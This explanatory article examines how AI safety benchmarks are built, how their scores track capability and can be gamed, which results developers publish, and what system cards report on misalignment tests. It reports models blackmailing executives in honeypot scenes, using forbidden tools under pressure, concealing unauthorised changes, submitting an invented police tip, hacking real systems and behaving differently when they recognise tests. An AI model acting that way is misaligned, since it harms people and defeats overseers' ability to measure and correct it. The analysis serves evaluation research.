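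TruthfulQA shows that making a score less correlated with capability can make it easier to game. When chat models wrote their own answers and an AI judge graded only their truthfulness, the correlation with capability was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the score also required answers to be informative. But a model can do well on the truthfulness-only version by replying "I have no comment" to every question.

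### Newer models and AI agents

Later researchers have studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of its two measures of capability was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had classed GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its creators had offered it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than people do, and found that its capabilities correlation was 77.7%. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because their labels do.

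Three of the four benchmarks had results for the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The three benchmarks rank the models differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, though AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of its lead may come from failing at the tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. GPT-4.1-nano led on InjecAgent and came 13th on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues don't consider these differences a fault in any of the benchmarks, which test different behaviours. But a customer who chooses an agent by its safety score will end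 up with a different one depending on the benchmark.

R-Judge has a more basic weakness. Its headline number, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.690 for R-Judge, where p is 0.527. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records safe, yet its F1 was 0.702, only slightly higher than the program's. A developer could raise a model's F1 by training it to label more records unsafe, though Wang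 and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing so.

As with calibration, how closely R-Judge tracks general capability depends on the metric used. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled harmless had a correlation of only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak documents. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding such acts, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the team extended the sample to 40 models, and it was +0.07 among the 19 added models alone. The uncertainty intervals for both samples and for the change between them include zero, so it is unclear whether there was a link in the first place or whether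 it weakened.

A small sample had already misled the team once. With seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models. Each scenario gives an agent a job and two tools for doing it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error. Messages from increasingly senior people then press the agent to finish, and the score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool. Under pressure, that share ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

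Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between their benchmark results and the models' Chatbot Arena scores. They describe it in one place as a link with risky behaviour and in another as a link with safety, so the sign is unclear. They conclude that capability and this kind of safety are largely decoupled. That may be true, but with only 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to +0.6. Arena scores are also a loose measure of capability, since they partly reflect voters' taste.

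### What a correlation can't settle

A safety test that correlates strongly with general capability may still measure safety. The test may just be measuring capability, but capability can also make a model safer. A model that has learned more pharmacology makes up fewer doses, so scores on a good test of made-up doses should rise with capability. A third possibility is that rich companies both build more capable models and spend more on safety training. The sample in *Safetywashing* is some evidence against this third explanation, because it includes whole families of models that presumably had similar training and differed mainly in size, but it can't distinguish between the first two.

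Ren and colleagues partly accept the point. They argue that if a safety property improves by itself as models grow, safety researchers should spend their time on properties that don't. This is sensible advice about priorities even when the test is valid.

If capability reliably made agents behave better or worse, the same pattern should appear among each company's own models. Wang and colleagues checked this for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and found correlations of +0.71 for Anthropic, +0.59 for OpenAI and −1.00 for Mistral. These rest on five, eight and four models respectively, and four models would fall into exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24. Still, the results don't support a general rule linking capability to behavior. o3-mini avoided the harmful acts in 99% of decisions, while DeepSeek-V3, which had a similar capability score, avoided them in 19%. Something other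 than capability as measured here caused that difference, and training choices are an obvious candidate.

The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in capability. The chat models of 2024 ranged from tiny to huge. If a test correlates at 0.8 with capability across such a range, the standard correction for a narrower range gives a correlation of about 0.3 among leading models whose capability varies a quarter as much. So a score that mostly reflects capability across years of releases can mostly reflect something else for a customer comparing this month's top five models.

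A low correlation proves even less, since a benchmark that graded models by tossing a coin would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. MACHIAVELLI is an example. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that neither it nor ETHICS has construct validity as a guide to how agents behave. Both tests show a model a short description and ask for a judgment or a choice from a few options. An agent at work has to find the relevant facts in a stream of emails and files, choose from many more possible actions, and deal with the results.

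Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether models' answers predict their actions is still an open empirical question. PropensityBench offers some evidence that they don't. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered no in more than 99% of cases, but many then used it anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8% of scenarios, and in 59.3% once the tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the instructions still stated the consequences.

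A test is better supported when its results agree with those of a different test of the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the result doesn't extend to safety in general because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. But it does suggest that AgentHarm measures something real that a capability exam would miss.

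Many benchmarks have problems that a correlation with capability would not reveal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. It found that 81% test only for risks the designers defined in advance, 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and 68% evaluate a single exchange with the model. Only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, and only 34% specify which risks they leave out. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as rough trends.

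Similar pass rates can hide large differences in how often a model fails in real use. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests occur in real conversations gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

### Scores that rise with nobody aiming at them

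A developer's truthfulness score can rise with each yearly release because each new model has more data and computing power behind it and therefore knows more. This can happen without anyone choosing the version for its score, training it on the test questions or hiding a bad result. A held-out test would confirm the gain, because the model really does give more true answers. But a reader who sees the score rise in every launch announcement may well take it for a record of the company's safety work.

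A model's published safety score can rise even when it is lower than the model's capability would predict. Suppose a line fitted through many developers' models predicts a truthfulness score of 40 + 8c, where c is the capability score. One developer's model last year had a c of 2 and scored 58, two points above the line. This year's model has a c of 3.5 and scores 67, one point below it. The published score rose by nine points, but the extra capability alone would predict a rise of twelve.

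A customer who wants fewer false answers can rely on the score of 67, but a regulator who wants to know how much the company does for safety learns almost nothing from the rise. The rise also doesn't show that the model poses less risk overall, because more capable models tend to have more dangerous knowledge too. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −87.5% between general capability and safety scores on the biology part of WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help people make weapons and scores models as safer the less they know.

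When safety scores tend to fall as capability rises, readers can make the opposite mistake and overlook safety work. If more capable models tend to flatter users more, as they did in 2024, a developer whose sycophancy score stays flat for three generations may have worked hard to keep it there. That flat score will impress fewer people than a rising score on a test that tracks capability, but it is then better evidence of safety work.

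Goodhart's law doesn't explain this, since nobody has put pressure on the score. Publication can add some pressure, because a company deciding which scores to show has a reason to prefer those that improve with every release. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing and say it is especially pronounced when the public or regulators are watching. That is plausible, but neither the Gemma example nor their correlations can establish a motive.

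Developers could publish more informative numbers. Ren and colleagues want every new safety test to be published with its correlation with general capability, and a developer could also report how far its model scores above or below what its general capability predicts. That measure would be unfair to a company that made its model safer by making it more capable. A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without particular safety training, provided its general capability stays about the same.

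Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep correcting for general ability if they have to remember to do it. Early researchers studying how image classifiers cope with blur and noise proposed measures that included this correction, but later researchers returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer scores with the correction built in, such as root-mean-square calibration error.

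## Which scores developers choose to publish at release

Developers decide which test results to show when they launch a model, and they seldom choose the same ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark in the 2025 launch announcements of 11 large developers. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release.

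A few tests appear in many of the announcements. The most common was AIME 2025, the problems from an American school maths competition, which appeared in 46.8% of them. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. Developers that report the same test may still disagree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others classed it as a reasoning test, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

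Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the announcements that tests for bias, harm or safety. This depends a little on definitions, because SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark in their data, and OpenAI counts it as a safety evaluation. The study also leaves out model cards, where developers usually put their safety results. It therefore shows that developers keep these results out of the document most people read, but not how much they publish elsewhere.

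### What the cards add

The cards contain more about safety, but little that a reader can compare across companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for published results from seven leading models on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, including HarmBench and BBQ. Its table has results in five of 63 cells, while a matching table of nine capability benchmarks has 36 results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

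A developer with an empty cell may still have tested that subject. Stanford HAI notes that labs run their own safety tests but rarely report results on a shared set of benchmarks, so a developer could publish many results from its own tests and still have an empty column.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It graded each on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no information to 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for outsiders.

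The study's design probably exaggerates that gap. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, so a paper on bias was bound to cover bias, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out.

The declines within companies are harder to dismiss. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then 1, 0, 0 and 1 for releases from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Google's reporting scored 3 for Gemini 1.5 and 0 for Gemini 2.0. The decline may not be permanent, since the average bias score across all developers rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. But that quarter had only 11 models, and reporting on environmental impact stayed near zero.

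Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One, at a commercial company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. The interviews are few and don't represent the industry, but they are direct evidence that some companies leave topics out to protect their reputation.

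Readers also have trouble checking the scores that are published. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

In the same pool, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Some settings may have been lost when the results were added to the database. But the team also compared 180 pairings for which both the developer and an outsider reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

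Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, since developers were the only source for 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% of results on benchmarks for AI agents. This is reassuring about tests that anyone can run, but it is weak evidence about tests that a company writes and grades itself.

There is also little sign that users download a model more when its card has a fuller safety section. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Almost all had a card and 75.2% had some safety content, but the number of safety-related terms in a card was almost unrelated to downloads. Counting terms is a crude way to judge a card, but any downloads that a card brings may not depend on its safety section.

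### How OpenAI replaced a saturated test

One of OpenAI's longest-running safety metrics measures whether a model produces content the company forbids, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Testers send the model requests for such content, another model grades the answers, and the score is the share of answers that contain nothing unsafe.

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page with results for its models. It included a standard set of requests and a harder "challenge" set. OpenAI explained on the page that tests become saturated as models improve and that the hub showed only a subset of its safety tests. NBC Miami reported that OpenAI promised to keep sharing the metrics.

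In the card for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, OpenAI wrote that recent models scored close to perfectly on the standard set. That card introduced a replacement, called Production Benchmarks, made of longer conversations that resemble real use. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for both sets and announced that the company would soon stop publishing the old one. In an October addendum, OpenAI put its results on forbidden content under the heading "Production Benchmarks". OpenAI still used the new set in its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports on challenging prompts.

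OpenAI probably didn't change test sets to hide a bad comparison, because the new set made that August's model card less flattering. The fast version of GPT-5 did worse on it than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in several categories. Two of the drops were statistically significant, one for threatening hate speech and one for sexually exploitative content. OpenAI published these results, said its researchers had judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and promised improvements in both categories. The old test had little room to show such drops because recent models score close to 100% on it, so the replacement also made the card more useful for diagnosis.

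The change also had drawbacks. Readers can no longer follow one score from the early models to the current ones, and the new set is biased. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 200 of the same 10,000 conversations, and 100 of those failures are shared. The models are equally safe, but on a set built from the old model's 200 failures, the new model will pass half and the old model none. If GPT-4o's failures went into the 2025 set, the set favoured GPT-5, which makes the two significant drops more believable.

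A change to OpenAI's jailbreak score is harder to defend. Both the hub and the GPT-5 card use StrongReject, a test that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks. The hub reported the share of safe answers against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each request, while the GPT-5 card reported the overall share. The card's jailbreak section gives no reason for the change.

The overall share is always at least as high as the stricter one, and it can be far higher. The fast GPT-5 model scored 93.4% on requests about non-violent crime. The stricter score would be about 93% if the failures were spread evenly over the jailbreaks, but 34% if they all came from the most effective tenth. OpenAI may simply have wanted a breakdown by subject, which the card provides, but customers worried about determined attackers lost the more relevant number.

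Developers also add tests to their model cards after public failures. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and the GPT-5 card included a sycophancy test. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 against GPT-4o's 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI had openly made a sycophancy score a training target by using it as a reward. The improvement seems to have been real, because in early trials with actual users, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

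### Ten tests, three published

Choosing among honest results can mislead readers even when nobody has tampered with a test. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on its new model and on a rival's. The two models are equally safe, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Sorted from best to worst, the developer's ten leads will on average be about

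+4.4, +2.8, +1.9, +1.1, +0.3, −0.3, −1.1, −1.9, −2.8, −4.4

The developer publishes the first three and truthfully reports an average lead of 3 points. It will nearly always have three wins to publish. With independent tests, the chance of winning at least three out of ten is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1024 ≈ 95%

If the developer had named its three tests in advance, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all of them. The rival can also publish its own best three, so both companies can claim to be ahead.

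Fresh questions would remove this lead, as fresh votes do on Chatbot Arena. They wouldn't help if the model really is strong on the three published tests and weak on some of the others. The scores would then be accurate, but readers would be wrong to judge the whole model by them.

The same freedom makes each score somewhat less likely to become a target. A manager who dislikes the model's privacy score can have engineers fix the fault, have them train on the test questions, or leave the score out of the model card. Leaving it out takes the least work. If every developer had to publish that score, fixing the fault and training on the test questions would both become more attractive. However, letting developers choose which scores to publish makes the report as a whole too favourable.

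This suggests that pressure should be strongest on the tests that readers expect to see. Among capability tests, AIME 2025 is close to being one of these, and a developer that left it out might have to explain why. The nearly empty table in the AI Index suggests that readers expect to see few safety benchmarks.

If sceptical readers knew which tests a developer ran, they could assume that every missing score was a bad one. The developer would then have to publish everything except its worst results, and soon those too. Without that knowledge, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld a score or never ran the test. A public list of tests, fixed before the results come in, would settle the question. The *Evaluation Cards* system has a field for a link to such a list, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the system is new.

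A list of test names wouldn't be quite enough, because many tests come in several versions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single right answer, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where they have to identify every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

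The tie was reassuring because a model that is better at virology is more dangerous in the wrong hands. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, and the report stated which version it used, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of picking the easy version to get a tie. But most readers couldn't have known that the choice of version hid an increase in ability.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

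### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover some of this reporting. All three concern severe, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| Rules | What large developers must publish | What can bring a penalty |
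|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and with each new frontier model a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Failing to publish, making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report serious incidents, or breaking the company's own framework; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework | Failing to publish or to report serious incidents, or making false statements; up to $1 million for a first violation |
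| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office | The code has no fines of its own; under the AI Act, breaching a provider's duties or giving regulators false information can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules sets a passing score. A developer that finds its model easy to jailbreak and reports this has met its duty to report. The EU's AI Act also obliges providers to reduce systemic risks, so the developer could still be penalized under it for failing to deal with the risk.

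The rules also leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the AI Act requires evaluations, including simulated attacks, without specifying which ones would be good evidence. They built an index from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models with several rewordings and scenarios for each question. When they counted only the worst result for each question instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of that fall comes from picking the lowest of several noisy results. But a developer that fully complies with the rules still has to decide how to combine its results, and that decision can change a score substantially.

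Many of the scores in a typical card fall outside these rules. Chae and colleagues note that the duties to disclose risks under the AI Act and California law apply mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Bias, flattery and everyday factual errors don't normally count as catastrophic risks, so a company can usually drop those scores from its next card without breaking SB 53.

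In California, a company's own framework can give a score legal weight. If the framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 20% on some test of dangerous knowledge, releasing one that scores 25% could lead to a fine. The company would then have a strong reason to get the score under 20% by whatever means it could. A company whose framework promises only to "consider" the result faces much less risk, so the law gives developers some reason to avoid precise limits.

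## Misalignment test results in developers' own system cards

Misalignment rates are among the scores that developers calculate and grade themselves. They measure the share of test runs in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. Anthropic has described how it trained its Claude models against one of these rates, which is the most direct public evidence of any safety score's effect on training.

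### From a staged scene to a percentage

Some misalignment tests use staged scenes that researchers call honeypots. A tester invents a company, gives the model a goal and an email account there, and adds a temptation to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The tester runs the scene many times because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. A second AI model, the grader, reads each transcript and decides whether the first one attempted blackmail.

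Automated auditing tests a wider range of behaviour. One model plays the user and steers a long conversation towards a worrying behaviour, and a grader then scores the transcript for traits such as deception or flattery.

The grader's mistakes matter most when the rate is low. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blackmail attempts but also flags 1% of harmless runs. If a model attempts blackmail half the time, the reported rate is 48%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 0.5%, the reported rate is

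0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5%

and two out of three flagged runs are false alarms. So somebody has to read the flagged transcripts, and a new grader can move a low rate even when the model hasn't changed.

A model with a perfect score, meaning no blackmail attempts in 100 runs, could still have a true blackmail rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The blackmail rate from Claude Opus 4 onwards

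In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an overview in a Brazilian magazine, adds that the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure doesn't describe everyday use. Anthropic published the later results in May 2026 in two posts, the short *Teaching Claude why* and the longer, more technical *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026).

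| Model | Blackmail rate | Did Anthropic train it on scenes like the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Up to 96% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Near zero | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, to May 2026 | 0% | No |

The rate first reached zero or nearly zero in the only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenes resembling the test. A reader who saw only the first three rows could reasonably suspect that the company had trained the models to pass the test, but the last row is harder to explain that way.

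The test conditions changed across the series. The 96% is the worst result from any version of the scenario, so the average fell by less than the table suggests. Later models may also have encountered the scenario in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 in their experiments because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail research. Exame notes that Anthropic acknowledged prior exposure to the scenario could affect results.

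Once every new model scores zero, the blackmail test can't show which is safest, so readers have to rely on the broader alignment assessment in the system cards. Anthropic revises that assessment over time and often reports the results as a comparison with earlier models. In the summary in the Mythos 5 card, for example, Anthropic described the model as roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models.

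### Training on lookalikes of the test

Kutasov and colleagues write that their "obvious first step" after Claude 4 was to train against the evaluation. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenes structured like the honeypots, in which a model could achieve a strong goal by unethical means. They trained copies of Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the model resisted, and measured how often each copy misbehaved on three honeypots: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

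| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Lookalike scenes in which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Lookalike scenes in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

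Training on about 10,000 transcripts, each showing a model resisting a temptation very like those in the test, lowered the misalignment rate by only seven percentage points, which surprised the researchers. Adding the model's reasons for resisting lowered it much more.

But the training on lookalikes did not lower misalignment on the automated audits, which the team had kept out of training. A gain that doesn't show up on a held-out test is one sign of targeting, and here the developer itself documented it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

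Unlike the test, the advice data in the last row puts the user in the dilemma, and the model only gives advice, with no tools to use and no threat to itself. A copy of Sonnet 4 trained on this small set matched the best honeypot result and had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave), the honeypot rate was 19%.

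Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic used similar methods in every released model from Opus 4.5 on, and says it kept the lookalike scenes out of their training.

If that account is right, the zero scores since Opus 4.5 are much better evidence than Haiku 4.5's. They still aren't independent of the test, because the team compared many versions of its training data by their honeypot rates. The test therefore helped to choose the training data even when the data contained nothing like it. This resembles picking the best of 27 models on Chatbot Arena, except that the team was choosing training data rather than a finished model. The audits reduce this concern, since training data that worked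 only on the honeypots should have led to bad results in the audits.

A sceptic could also argue that the stories taught the model only how an AI behaves in stories. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think that Claude treated the blackmail scene as the opening of a drama and played the kind of AI it knew from science fiction. On one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. New stories could change how the model acts in fictional scenes but have less effect on how it handles real tasks, such as processing invoices. The gains on the audits are evidence against this, but the audits are also simulations.

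### Failures in other scenes

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail research, Anthropic looked for new failures in simulated workplaces and found models altering records, hiding changes to code, mislabelling transcripts and coaching a human to act for them. Exame reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs of one research scenario and concealed 11 of them. The researchers warned against ranking models by these results, because they had picked scenarios that produced failures and run each only 20 times per model.

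Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model to score a perfect zero on the blackmail test, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a real police website. It had been asked to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages, and it came across the police page and filled in the form. According to Exame, the police system classed the message as spam and it never reached the investigation. The model's instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms. This looks more like carelessness than scheming, and the blackmail test wasn't designed to catch it. A customer would have been wrong to take the zero to mean that the model was safe to leave alone with a web browser.

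Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave differently when it does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, x its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and y its rate in runs that it takes for real. Then

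measured rate = a × x + (1 − a) × y

Suppose last year's model recognised 20% of its tests as tests, behaved perfectly in those, and misbehaved in 10% of the others. Its measured misbehaviour rate would be 8%. If this year's model misbehaves just as often when it thinks the situation is real but recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate would be 1%. The card would show an eightfold improvement even though the model behaves the same as before for users.

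To rule this out, a reader needs to know how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and developers can't measure that well. They can count the runs in which the model mentions the test in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, which is harder to interpret.

Several 2026 cards report good behaviour together with high or rising awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic called rates of awareness significant and added that the model didn't always put it into words. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6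 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of awareness.

Mowshowitz, a critic who writes a widely read AI newsletter, goes further than the developers. He argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, and that unless it changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. He may be right, but he is extrapolating. A rise in both numbers doesn't show that awareness caused the good behaviour. To show that, a researcher would have to vary only how obvious the test is.

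Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. If Claude blackmailed the executive because the scene read like fiction, recognising that it wasn't real made the result worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious example, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems in four cases during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed the briefing had reason to think that nothing it attacked was real.

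A developer can't simply subtract the effect of a model's awareness of being tested from its score, because that awareness can push the score up or down depending on the test. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it listed among the limitations that awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company expects more realistic tests to help but admits that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect.

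### Contamination and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Contamination means that test material has entered a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect text from the web, including published scenarios and the articles and forum threads about them. A famous test is therefore more exposed than an obscure one, and publication can make a safety score less reliable even if no developer tries to improve it.

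Anthropic treats contamination and Goodhart's Law as risks in its own safety case. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers them in less than a page, under the heading "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". The equivalent section of the *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is about three pages long, and its heading refers only to the "risks".

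*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than the other two companies do, but that this card leaves out certain details about contaminated training data that Anthropic had given before. It also finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test systems, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

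Good scores are harder to interpret when readers know that some tests leaked but not which ones, because they have to discount every result a little instead of only the affected ones. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for withholding the details, such as to avoid pointing people to the leaked answers.

Simula is more critical of how the card presents safety results that got worse. Anthropic reports in the card that tests by the British government's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula accepts that Anthropic disclosed this but thinks the company played it down by putting it under a reassuring headline. Simula also says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions.

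"Seven times" could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of the danger. The two accounts seem to conflict on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Simula lists weaker resistance to it, while Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test of it. These findings can both be true if they come from different tests.

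### METR's review of the risk report

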